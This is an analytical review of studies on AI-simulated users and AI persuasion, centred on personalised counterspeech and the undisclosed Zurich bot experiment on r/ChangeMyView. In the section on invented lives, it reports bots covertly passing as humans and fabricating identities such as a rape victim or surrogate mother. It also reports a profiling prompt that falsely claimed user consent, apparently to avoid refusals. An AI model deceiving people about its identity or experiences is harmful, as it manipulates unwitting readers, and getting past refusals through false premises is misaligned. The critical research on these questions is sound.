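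Ordinary fine-tuning scored only 6.5, worse than no training. Wu and colleagues found that its responses copied users' tone well but were often too long and took the opposite side. This seems to conflict with the English results on X, perhaps partly because the two studies measured different things. Embedding distance is a poor guide to stance, so a fine-tuned reply with the right subject and tone but the wrong opinion could score well on X and badly here. The studies also used different data and described users differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

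In a further test, 111 people wrote a response to a Reddit post and rated three simulated versions of it for similarity. HumanLM's version was the most similar for 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% for untuned Qwen3-8B with reasoning and 27.9% for a model trained with reinforcement learning on whole responses only. HumanLM's average similarity rating was 6.5 out of 10, a much more favourable result than 13 out of 100. The paper gives two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of people who found HumanLM's version mostly or almost entirely similar to their own.

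The posts were about personal dilemmas, where many people would give similar advice, and nobody rated a response written for someone else's profile, so some of the similarity may come from HumanLM writing what most people would say. The method also doesn't show what users felt, because GPT-5 mini could only judge whether a belief or emotion was consistent with their words.

### Do frontier models do better?

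Schwager and colleagues, Münker and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all used models with at most 8 billion parameters to imitate the users. Frontier models are far more capable in general, but the published tests suggest that their greater capability helps surprisingly little with imitating a user.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, gave models a user's past posts and a profile and had them write the user's next message on Reddit or in a chat with an assistant. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged which of two messages the real user had written. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B did little better than untuned Qwen3-8B at passing for the user. Both wrote long, hedged replies that sounded like an assistant's. But on Reddit, GPT-5 covered more of the real user's points than most models, probably because its replies were so long.

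The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B directly to pass for the user, and it outperformed both larger models. Human judges mistook its Reddit replies for the user's own about half the time.

The 27-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on users' real behaviour also scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the average quality of individual responses (59.7 against 54.3).

Kang (2026) argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* that many reported failures come from asking an instruction-tuned assistant to play a user, and that a model trained only to continue human text would do better. The long, hedged replies from GPT-5 fit this explanation. It also suggests that the next assistant model could be much better at mathematics and still write unconvincing tweets.

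HumanLM does not make up for the difference in general ability. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested it on social reasoning, and it trailed both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 on most tests. On one test it scored 50, against 80 for Opus 5 and 68 for GPT-5.5, though it matched Opus 5 on another. None of these tests involve predicting a particular person's comments, so they can't show which model would imitate Anna best.

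The advantage of a history over a profile may also shrink in stronger models. In *APeB*, GPT-5.2 picked the right item 25.4% of the time from a raw history and 25.3% from a list of preferences extracted from it. Two weaker models did slightly better with the list. However, GPT-5.2 had written the list for the current request, so it was more relevant than a general profile would be. Wang and colleagues found that their trained model passed for the user about equally well with a profile or a history, but was worse at reproducing what the user had said when it had only a profile. A profile may therefore be enough to imitate Anna convincingly, but a researcher who wants to know her opinion would do better to keep her posts.

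All of these studies used models older than GPT-6, and none tested a frontier model on Schwager's hidden replies. Huang's comparison of pushback included GPT-6 models and still found clear differences between the models and real users.

### What simulated users can stand in for

The evidence supports using simulated users to prepare a study. They can reveal a confusing question in a survey or a fault in moderation software before real people see it, and mistakes at that stage do little harm. Fine-tuned models can also produce test data that looks realistic in length and style.

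Estimating the opinions of a population is more promising than predicting individuals, but the estimates still need checking. Kang gave models invented life stories and matched the stories to the demographics of people in Pew Research Center surveys. The resulting spread of opinions was closer to the real one than those produced by earlier methods. Researchers could check this because Pew had already asked the questions. For a new question, they would have to ask at least some real people to check the simulation.

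Adding more simulated people doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the error for each one consists of a bias b that they all share and a random part with standard deviation σ. The average of n simulated people then has a typical error of

√(b² + σ²/n)

If the bias b is 0.2 and the spread of opinions σ is 1, then 10,000 simulated people give an error of about 0.20, almost all of it bias. A random sample of 100 real people with the same spread of opinions has no such bias and gives an error of 0.10. The exaggerated partisanship on X is an example of an error that many simulated users share.

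Fitting aggregate data doesn't guarantee that a model will be accurate about each person. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, trained a model to forecast prices in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and then used it to simulate individuals. For this reason, they tested it separately on individual responses. A simulation shouldn't replace the real person in an interview, and no one should attribute its opinions to that person.

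Whole conversations are even harder to simulate. *ThreadBench* (2026) found that existing simulators produced Reddit discussions that differed substantially from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a similar gap in conversations with AI assistants, measuring how far simulated users' behaviour diverged from that of real users. In conversations about coding, the divergence was 0.63 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against a baseline of 0.32 for real users.

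These tests also don't measure whether a user would reply at all. Schwager's test starts from a post that the user did answer, and Zhang and colleagues point out that their data doesn't show whether someone ignored a thread or never saw it. Most people scroll past most posts, so a simulation in which everyone replies can't show who would speak up, or whether a new rule would drive some users away.

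Predicting the effect of an intervention is even riskier. The hidden replies in Schwager's test were written in the same circumstances as the rest of the user's history. A model could predict many of them correctly and still be wrong about what the user would do after a warning from a moderator, especially if the user had never experienced anything like it.

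## Writing back to people with their own history: replies to toxic Reddit comments

Researchers have also given models a person's history so that the models can write to that person. In *Contextualized Counterspeech*, an early study first posted in December 2024, Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2025) had a model write civil replies to toxic political comments on Reddit, sometimes with the commenter's earlier posts in the prompt. Such replies, known as counterspeech, challenge a comment instead of removing it.

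Paid raters thought that one version of the reply, which used both the thread and the commenter's history, was more likely than a generic reply to bring the commenter back to civil discussion. But the commenters never saw the replies, so the study measured only how persuasive the replies seemed to strangers.

### How the researchers generated the replies

The comments came from five subreddits about US politics, including r/politics and r/The_Donald. The researchers kept 128 comments that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more for toxicity and that had at least two earlier messages in the thread. Some were mild, such as one that called somebody an idiot and ended in "haha", but the prompt told the model that it was a moderator responding to hate speech.

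The model was Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model from Meta. The baseline version received only the toxic comment. The researchers then tried four kinds of extra information:

- **Community style:** fine-tuning on about 7,500 pairs of comments and replies from the five subreddits.
- **Conversation:** up to two earlier messages from the thread, placed in the prompt.
- **Real history:** ten earlier comments by the target reader, from anywhere on Reddit.
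- **Written profile:** a summary of the target reader's writing style, vocabulary and interests, which a Llama 2 model wrote from twenty earlier comments.

They also fine-tuned some versions on one or both of two collections of human-written counterspeech. This gave them six models, the original and five fine-tuned ones. They ran each model with and without the thread, and with a history, a profile or neither, which makes 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 configurations. Each configuration answered all 128 comments, producing 4,608 replies.

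The history prompt also told the model to use the posts to understand the user's style and personalise the reply, so any effect could come from that instruction rather than the posts. Giving the model the same instruction with a stranger's posts would help separate the two effects.

### What the history added on the automatic measures

The researchers scored the replies with formulas before asking people about them. Two of the scores concern personalisation. One measures how many words a reply shares with the target reader's earlier comments, and the other correlates the reply with those comments on more than 130 features of grammar and sentence structure.

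Every configuration with a history has a twin that differs only in lacking one, so the published scores allow a fair comparison. These are averages over the twelve matched sets:

| | Neither | Real history | Written profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the toxic comment | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| Words shared with the reader's posts | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.142 |
| Similarity to the reader's writing style | 0.486 | 0.506 | 0.502 |
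| Toxicity of the reply | 0.170 | 0.123 | 0.137 |

The history brought the style of the replies slightly closer to the reader's in all twelve sets, but had no overall effect on shared words. The profile slightly increased both the similarity in style and the number of shared words. The drop in toxicity came from the fine-tuned models. In the original model, without the thread, average toxicity rose from 0.050 to 0.063 with a history and to 0.113 with a profile.

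Adding the thread to the original model's prompt barely changed the word overlap with the toxic comment (0.117 to 0.120). In a model already trained on one of the counterspeech collections, community fine-tuning raised that overlap from 0.129 to 0.181, but also raised toxicity from 0.119 to 0.176.

An extended version of the study, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026), includes a regression in which a history on its own makes the style more like the reader's for every model used, once the interaction terms are added. The paper says that a history makes the style less like the reader's, which seems to contradict the table, but this claim comes from reading one regression term in isolation. That term describes a model that is neither the original nor fine-tuned on counterspeech, and the study included no such model.

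Both personalisation scores measure how closely a reply imitates the user's writing. A reply that copied an angry user's vocabulary and sentence structure would score well, even if the user found it insulting.

### What the raters thought

The researchers picked seven configurations for human evaluation. These were the baseline and, from each of three groups, the configurations that scored best and worst on the automatic measures. The groups used only community or thread information, only personal information, or both. The researchers took the 20 most typical replies from each configuration. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, 2,444 people rated replies after seeing only the toxic comment. Another 2,353 also saw the subreddit's name, the previous message and a summary of the comment's author.

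Raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether it was suitable as counterspeech. Two questions about persuasion covered whether the reply would bring the comment's author back to civil discussion and whether it would do the same for the whole conversation.

Among raters who did not see the context, the original model given both the thread and the history scored significantly higher than the baseline on suitability and on persuading the author. Given only the thread, it was not significantly better than the baseline on any measure. Among raters who saw the context, the thread-only version was the one with a significant advantage in persuading the author, while the version with the history stood out mainly for seeming more personalised.

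The effect of the history would be clearest from a direct comparison between replies generated with the thread and the user's history and replies generated with the thread alone. Cima and colleagues report only how each version compares with the baseline. One version can differ significantly from the baseline while the other doesn't, even if the two hardly differ from each other. The replies with a history were also longer, averaging 74 tokens against 59, and raters may have preferred longer replies. The human evaluation therefore supports adding context to the prompt, but doesn't show that the history contributed much.

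In one published example, the model was given the history of a user who had called the Christian god a "genocidal lunatic". The reply acknowledged strong feelings about religion, asked for respect and invited constructive dialogue. Nothing in it seems to depend on who wrote the comment.

Individual raters also agreed very little. For the question about persuading the author, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.002, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. Consistent differences between replies therefore explain only roughly 0.2% of the variation in the ratings. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the replies' true averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.04 points (√0.002). With over 2,000 raters, such small differences can still be statistically significant.

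### Why the automatic scores favoured the wrong replies

The automatic scores and the raters ranked the seven configurations very differently. Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was −0.05 between the automatic ranking and that of the raters without context, and −0.43 between the automatic ranking and that of the raters with context. Seven configurations make 21 pairs, and the automatic ranking ordered 10 of them the same way as the raters without context and 6 the same way as the raters with it. The two groups of raters agreed with each other on 17.

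The two versions that raters liked best had come last in their categories on the automatic scores. One version that had come top combined community style, the thread and the history, and raters scored it below the baseline on everything except sounding human. In the extended study, Cima and colleagues found that 90.6% of its replies contained no sign of moderation, such as an appeal to the rules or a request to the commenter. When a commenter joked that "Obama" and "Osama" differ by the letters B and S, it replied, "I think you're confusing 'BS' with 'BS'."

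The original model never made this mistake when given the same thread and history, so the cause was fine-tuning rather than too much personal information. One of the counterspeech collections consists of rebuttals that don't address the offender, and the Reddit data consists of ordinary conversation. After fine-tuning, the models wrote like forum members and no longer replied as a moderator would. Fine-tuning on real comments helped models imitate English-speaking X users, but here that kind of realism worked against the purpose of the reply.

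### Raw posts or a summary

The raters never saw a reply based on a written profile, so the study can't show whether people prefer those to replies based on raw posts. The automatic comparison is also unreliable, because the original model cut off more than half of its replies when it had a profile. The extended study repeated the automatic tests with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but didn't have people rate the new replies. Qwen3-8B did better on some measures and worse on others.

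*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* provides better evidence on this choice, although its models predict persuasion and don't write the messages. It uses r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The person whose history goes into the prompt therefore also judges whether the comment was persuasive. A model receives the post, a comment and some information about the poster, and predicts whether the comment earned a delta.

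| Information about the poster | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Llama 3.3 70B | F1, GPT-4o mini | AUC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUC, Llama 3.3 70B | AUC, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346 | 0.328 | 0.253 | 0.568 | 0.654 | 0.642 |
| Selected raw posts | 0.295 | 0.418 | 0.132 | 0.542 | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| General summary (HSumm method) | 0.324 | 0.406 | 0.113 | 0.597 | 0.662 | 0.621 |
| Profile trained for this task | 0.400 | 0.466 | 0.279 | 0.616 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

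Raw posts and general summaries both gave mixed results. The best profiles came from a model trained to favour descriptions that led to correct predictions. Profiles of the poster's demographics did much worse than these.

F1 depends partly on how readily a model predicts success, which could explain some of its large improvement. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the comments, so it is more relevant to somebody choosing among a hundred messages for Anna. The trained profile raised AUC by only 0.029 for Llama 3.3 70B and lowered it slightly for GPT-4o mini.

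The most useful posts also differed between models. Two models' top five posts for a given prediction had only about 1.25 in common on average, and their full rankings were almost unrelated. If persuading someone depended on a few particular posts, the top fives should have overlapped more. Noise in the usefulness scores may explain some of the difference.

### Rated persuasion and real persuasion

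Raters can strongly prefer a message without knowing whether it would work. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) took 100 posts from r/ChangeMyView and paired a human comment that had changed the poster's view with an argument by GPT-3.5. In 83 cases, most raters thought the model's argument was more likely to change the poster's view. The posters never saw those arguments, so, as Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge, the raters could "only speculate" about whether they would have worked better than the human comments.

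Unlike the raters of counterspeech, these raters agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.79, but they could still have been wrong about the poster. In 42 cases their own positions on the two arguments differed, and in 37 of these they picked the one they agreed with, so they may have been reporting what appealed to them.

Persuasiveness ratings can also fail to reflect an effect. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a study of donation appeals, generic AI-written appeals scored 4.94 for persuasiveness and personalised ones scored 4.93. But in the second of the study's two experiments, personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

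Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran a field experiment with 2,664 users who had posted hateful content on X. Some received a prewritten generic message, others a reply that Llama 3 70B had tailored to their post, and a control group received nothing. Over the next two weeks, the researchers tracked whether users deleted the post, how many hateful posts they wrote and how toxic their language was. Generic warnings about the consequences of hate speech reduced it, but the tailored replies did not and may have made it worse.

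This shows that strangers' ratings are weak evidence that tailored replies will work. The model saw only the hateful post, though, so replies that draw on the user's history might still work.

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to using a person's own history, though that history was a single comment. Working with seven large subreddits, they found users whose toxic comments moderators had removed and invited them to talk to a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and its prompt included the removed comment. The study had 893 participants, including a control group that had no conversation.

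Users' toxic behaviour did not change significantly compared with the control group's over the four weeks after the removal, although some users thanked the bot or promised to do better. In the second round, the bots were more casual and asked broader questions about online behaviour. About 34% of those conversations included some self-reflection, up from 12% in the first round, and 11% included some hostility, down from 29%.

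The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and habits are harder to change than opinions. But a judge reading only the transcripts would have greatly overestimated the effect. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) suggests a more immediate outcome to measure, namely whether the author of a hateful comment returns to the conversation after counterspeech and, if so, whether their new comments are still hateful.

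### The same method for moderation and manipulation

Little of this method is specific to moderation. The program collects a person's public comments, puts them in a prompt and asks for a reply suited to that person. Someone who wanted to discourage Anna from voting could change only the goal stated in the prompt. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their techniques for "manipulative, deceptive, or politically targeted persuasion at scale". They recommend disclosing the use of AI, having people review the replies, limiting profiling and letting users opt out.

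Those safeguards depend on whoever runs the system. In the counterspeech study, the researchers kept age and gender out of the profiles with a sentence in the prompt instructing the model not to infer them. But an undisclosed experiment on r/ChangeMyView used attributes inferred from users' posts. Even research meant to reduce hate speech can resemble an influence campaign. Bär and colleagues sent their replies from accounts they had set up at least three months earlier to look like ordinary users, for example by posting about beautiful sunsets.

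## The undisclosed persuasion experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView. The people who received the replies decided whether to award a delta, so this experiment, unlike the counterspeech study, recorded how the target readers reacted. Some of the replies drew on attributes that a model had inferred from the target reader's Reddit history. This design could have shown whether personalised messages change more minds than generic ones, but the experiment was far too small.

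The researchers gave up their plans to publish after a public outcry. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract they released anonymously, describes their method and results.

### From a new post to a reply

The researchers put each new post through six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, filtered out posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, the earliest training cutoff among the models.
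2. A program assigned the post at random to the generic, personalised or style-matched condition, balancing the three for topic and reading difficulty.
3. In the personalised condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The writing models drafted 16 replies.
5. A model acting as judge compared the drafts in a knockout tournament until one remained.
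6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the drafts for the generic and personalised conditions. In the generic condition, they received only the title and text of the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the five attributes. For the style-matched condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on earlier comments that had earned deltas.

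The writing models saw only a very short written profile of the user, not the user's history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling prompt, which offered six age bands, three genders, five ethnic groups and three political orientations, with "unknown" as a further option for each. That allows 270 complete profiles (6 × 3 × 5 × 3) before adding a location. The profile left out everything else in the 100 posts, such as which arguments had changed the poster's mind before.

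The researchers presented this two-step process as a way to protect users' privacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Because of it, they did not test what happens when the writing model has a real history in its prompt. Demographic profiles did poorly in the earlier work on predicting deltas in this forum, so five attributes may have been a weak form of personalisation.

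### The gain from personalisation

| | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Style-matched | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty around it. The Decoder nevertheless took this to mean that personalised AI was the most persuasive.

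The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and left out the ones that later disappeared from the forum, which reduced the sample to 478. They don't give the size of each group. An equal split would put about 159 posts in each, and that number reproduces all three published intervals for the AI replies. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each based on n posts, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

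With rates of 0.180 and 0.168 and n = 159, the standard error of the difference is 0.043. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 8.3 points, so the 95% interval for the gain is −7.1 to +9.5 points. Personalisation could have cut the success rate by about two fifths or raised it by more than half. The study therefore does not show that personalisation helped, or that it made no difference.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points, a study would need roughly 15,600 posts in each group. This experiment produced 478 usable posts in four months, and at that pace filling two such groups would take more than twenty years. Even if none of the 1,061 posts had been deleted, the margin of error would have been about 5.6 points.

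Even a precise estimate would have answered a fairly narrow question, because the generic replies already responded to the target reader's own reasoning. People on r/ChangeMyView explain what they believe and why. In one published example, the poster wants higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages, and argues that these teachers have better-paid options elsewhere and that voters would accept a targeted rise more easily. Learning that the poster is, say, a centrist man in his thirties wouldn't add much. Someone writing to Anna about tariffs will rarely have such a clear statement of her reasons, so her attributes might matter more. Controlled experiments are better suited to testing whether they do.

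Two further problems could have hidden a benefit. Some of the inferred attributes may have been wrong, and the researchers don't report whether they gave the attributes to the judge. Without them, the judge could easily have rejected the drafts that suited the poster best.

The evidence about style is a little stronger. Style-matched replies earned deltas 7.8 percentage points less often than generic ones, with a margin of error of 7.3 points, so they were probably less persuasive. Fine-tuning on forum conversation also backfired in the counterspeech study. But the style-matched condition used one model, while the others used three, so fine-tuning may not explain the lower rate.

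### Were the bots better than people?

The researchers claim that the AI replies were three to six times as successful as human ones. They also report that the personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of users who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment, and than 98% of the "experts" among them, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The researchers add that this approaches levels that experts associate with existential risk from AI. Their conclusion rests on about 29 deltas (an 18% success rate on 159 posts), which is little evidence for such a strong claim.

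Some features of the comparison are fair, or even favour the humans. The baseline includes only direct replies to the post, which the forum's rules require to challenge the poster's view. A human comment counted as successful if anyone earned a delta anywhere in the discussion below it. The researchers also report that the result held after they accounted for how quickly the bots replied.

The comparison is harder to interpret because each AI reply was chosen from 16 drafts, and few people write 16 replies and post one. If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The judge surely didn't always find the best draft, but even a mediocre judge would do better than a random pick. The comparison is a fair measure of what a manipulator could achieve, since drafts cost almost nothing, but it doesn't show that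 a typical AI reply is more persuasive than a typical human one.

The missing posts could also have inflated the success rate. If people who ignored their replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample would contain too many people willing to award deltas. The researchers don't say whether they also removed deleted posts from the human baseline. Assuming the 478 remaining posts were split equally across conditions, they produced about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced any, the success rate over all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, still more than double the human baseline.

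A cruder count also suggests that the headline rates are on the high side. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. The comment total may include follow-up replies and comments that Reddit had hidden, so this isn't a corrected estimate.

### Invented lives

The bots could also make up personal experiences. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted a planned prompt that forbade lying about "facts and real events" but allowed the model to invent a persona with a past. One bot claimed to have a Hispanic wife whose relatives had immigrated legally and wanted tight border controls. Another argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the result might only show that debaters who can invent a life story are more persuasive than those who stick to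 the truth.

The bots' comments often contained fabricated identities and experiences. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. About 43% claimed a first-person identity, such as belonging to a profession or ethnic group, or having survived something. About 65% appealed to personal experience. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, assigned these labels, and Jaidka and Ahmed found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of the identity labels by hand.

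The generic replies probably included many invented identities too, although The Decoder suggests that these belonged to the personalised condition. If each condition supplied about a third of the comments, the personalised one alone couldn't account for 43%. Personas may therefore help to explain why both conditions beat the human baseline without explaining the small gap between them.

Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 93% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the poster and that 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. They contrast this with earlier studies, in which most human counterarguments on the forum made no appeal to authority. But those studies covered different threads, and nobody has tested which of these habits led posters to award deltas. Running the same models with and without permission to invent a persona would at least show whether the life stories helped.

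An AI advantage over people is plausible in any case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which consenting participants were randomly assigned to chat with either a human persuader or an AI. This is a much cleaner comparison than the Reddit experiment, and the AI was still more persuasive.

### What a delta measures

A poster can award a delta for reconsidering a view without giving it up. In an exchange the researchers reproduce, the poster who wanted higher pay for some teachers awards a delta and thanks a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored. The poster may well have gone on supporting the policy. Nobody asked posters for their opinions before and after the exchanges, or checked their opinions a month later. A delta is also a public courtesy in a community that values open-mindedness, so some posters may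 award one for a good effort.

These posters had also asked strangers to argue with them, so they knew the replies were meant to persuade, even though the bots hid that they were AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) shows how much knowing this might matter. Some of the experiment's 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much.

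The stealthy chatbot may have had few chances to argue, because it had to wait for the subject to come up. Still, r/ChangeMyView is more like the open conversation than the stealthy one, so its delta rates are a poor guide to how well bots could persuade people who never asked for a debate.

The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether such bots would escape notice. The researchers write that no user raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. But Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding those accounts' posts from everyone else. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, but didn't say how. This doesn't show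 that Reddit could recognise AI-written text, because new accounts that post on a schedule can look suspicious whatever they write.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation, pointed out that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and said they would have refused permission. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the personas they objected to: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators were also angry about the profiling and complained that the researchers had started personalising the comments without a new ethics review.

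The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They argued that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment on persuasion, and that studies with consent therefore can't show how people would respond to a real manipulator. They also said that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that they had reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. That review can't have been very strict, since The Decoder describes one account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

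The argument about awareness is partly convincing. The moderators noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion without unwitting participants by using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. But that method can't show how the original poster would have reacted to a new argument, and outsiders' guesses about this are unreliable.

The argument doesn't justify hiding the experiment from the moderators. They could have known about it without telling the members, and expecting them to refuse is not a good reason for not asking. Seven large subreddits cooperated with Foote and colleagues on their chatbot experiment on toxic users. Members could also have agreed in advance to a long study in which AI would write some of the replies and they wouldn't know which. Testing whether AI can persuade people doesn't require it to pose as a rape victim.

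The most intrusive part of the experiment also produced no useful result. The researchers used a model to profile people from 100 of their posts and comments, but the sample was too small to tell whether the profiles had any effect. The profiling prompt falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably to stop it from refusing.

Outside ethicists mostly sided with the moderators. Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national commission on biomedical ethics, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants must know about possible risks, even low ones. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, but that researchers should involve the communities they study in planning a project.

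### The university, Reddit and the paper

The University of Zurich's position changed as the criticism grew. In its first reply to the moderators, it said the project offered important insights and carried minimal risks, that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The researchers maintained that the ethics committee had approved their approach and had accepted that prior consent was impractical.

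A university spokesperson later said that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" when it reviewed it in 2024, and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not fully comply with the rules.

The university then told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the university was therefore not responsible. The public statements don't explain how this fits with the formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner expressed concern about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation at that point, partly because it was unclear whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

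Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. It later said it had also improved its automated tools for detecting such accounts. The university's ethics committee announced that it would review projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments on them, though neither step would make its advice binding.

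The researchers issued a fuller apology, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. They took the extended abstract offline, though Retraction Watch kept a copy. The comments remain available, so Jaidka and Ahmed could study them in 2026. But the released archive doesn't show which condition each comment came from, so other researchers can't use it to redo the comparison between personalised and generic replies.

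## Controlled tests of whether tailored messages persuade more

The r/ChangeMyView experiment was too small to show whether knowing the target reader helps. Randomised experiments with consenting participants provide better evidence. In the largest, conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and personalisation added less than half a point. The much larger headline figure from a better-known experiment compares a personalised AI with human debaters rather than with a generic AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation.

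### GPT-4 against human debaters

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use these details to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

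The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human who knew nothing about the participant:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Their preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives 81.7% for the top row, based on 820 participants.

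The 81.2% figure is a rise in the odds, which are the probability of ending the debate above a given point on the scale divided by the probability of ending at or below it. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of people, or 81% more people. Suppose 30% of people who debated a human finished at 4 or 5. Their odds would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to a probability of 44%. If only 10% had finished that high against a human, the same rise in odds would give a probability of 17%.

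The paper also reports that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, which is the same result in another form (1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644). That figure excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive, which could be common on a five-point scale. A simpler analysis put GPT-4's lead at 0.36 of a point on that scale.

The human debaters were also a weak comparison. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move away from their opponent's position and towards the one they had been told to argue. Part of GPT-4's lead therefore comes from avoiding this shift.

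Measuring the effect of the personal details requires comparing GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, a rise of 48.7% in the odds. The P value for this difference is 0.07, and the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The original paper reported P = 0.04 and called the difference statistically significant because of a calculation error, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* (2026). They now say that this comparison can't conclusively establish a benefit from personalisation. An experiment would need about 350 debates per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 48.7%, and this one had 150.

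In Salvi's published figures, having the opponent's demographics explained only part of GPT-4's lead over people, and possibly none of it. Other researchers have sometimes credited the demographics with the whole lead. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), a debate experiment with 33 participants, describes Salvi's result as showing that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had this information.

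### The large UK study

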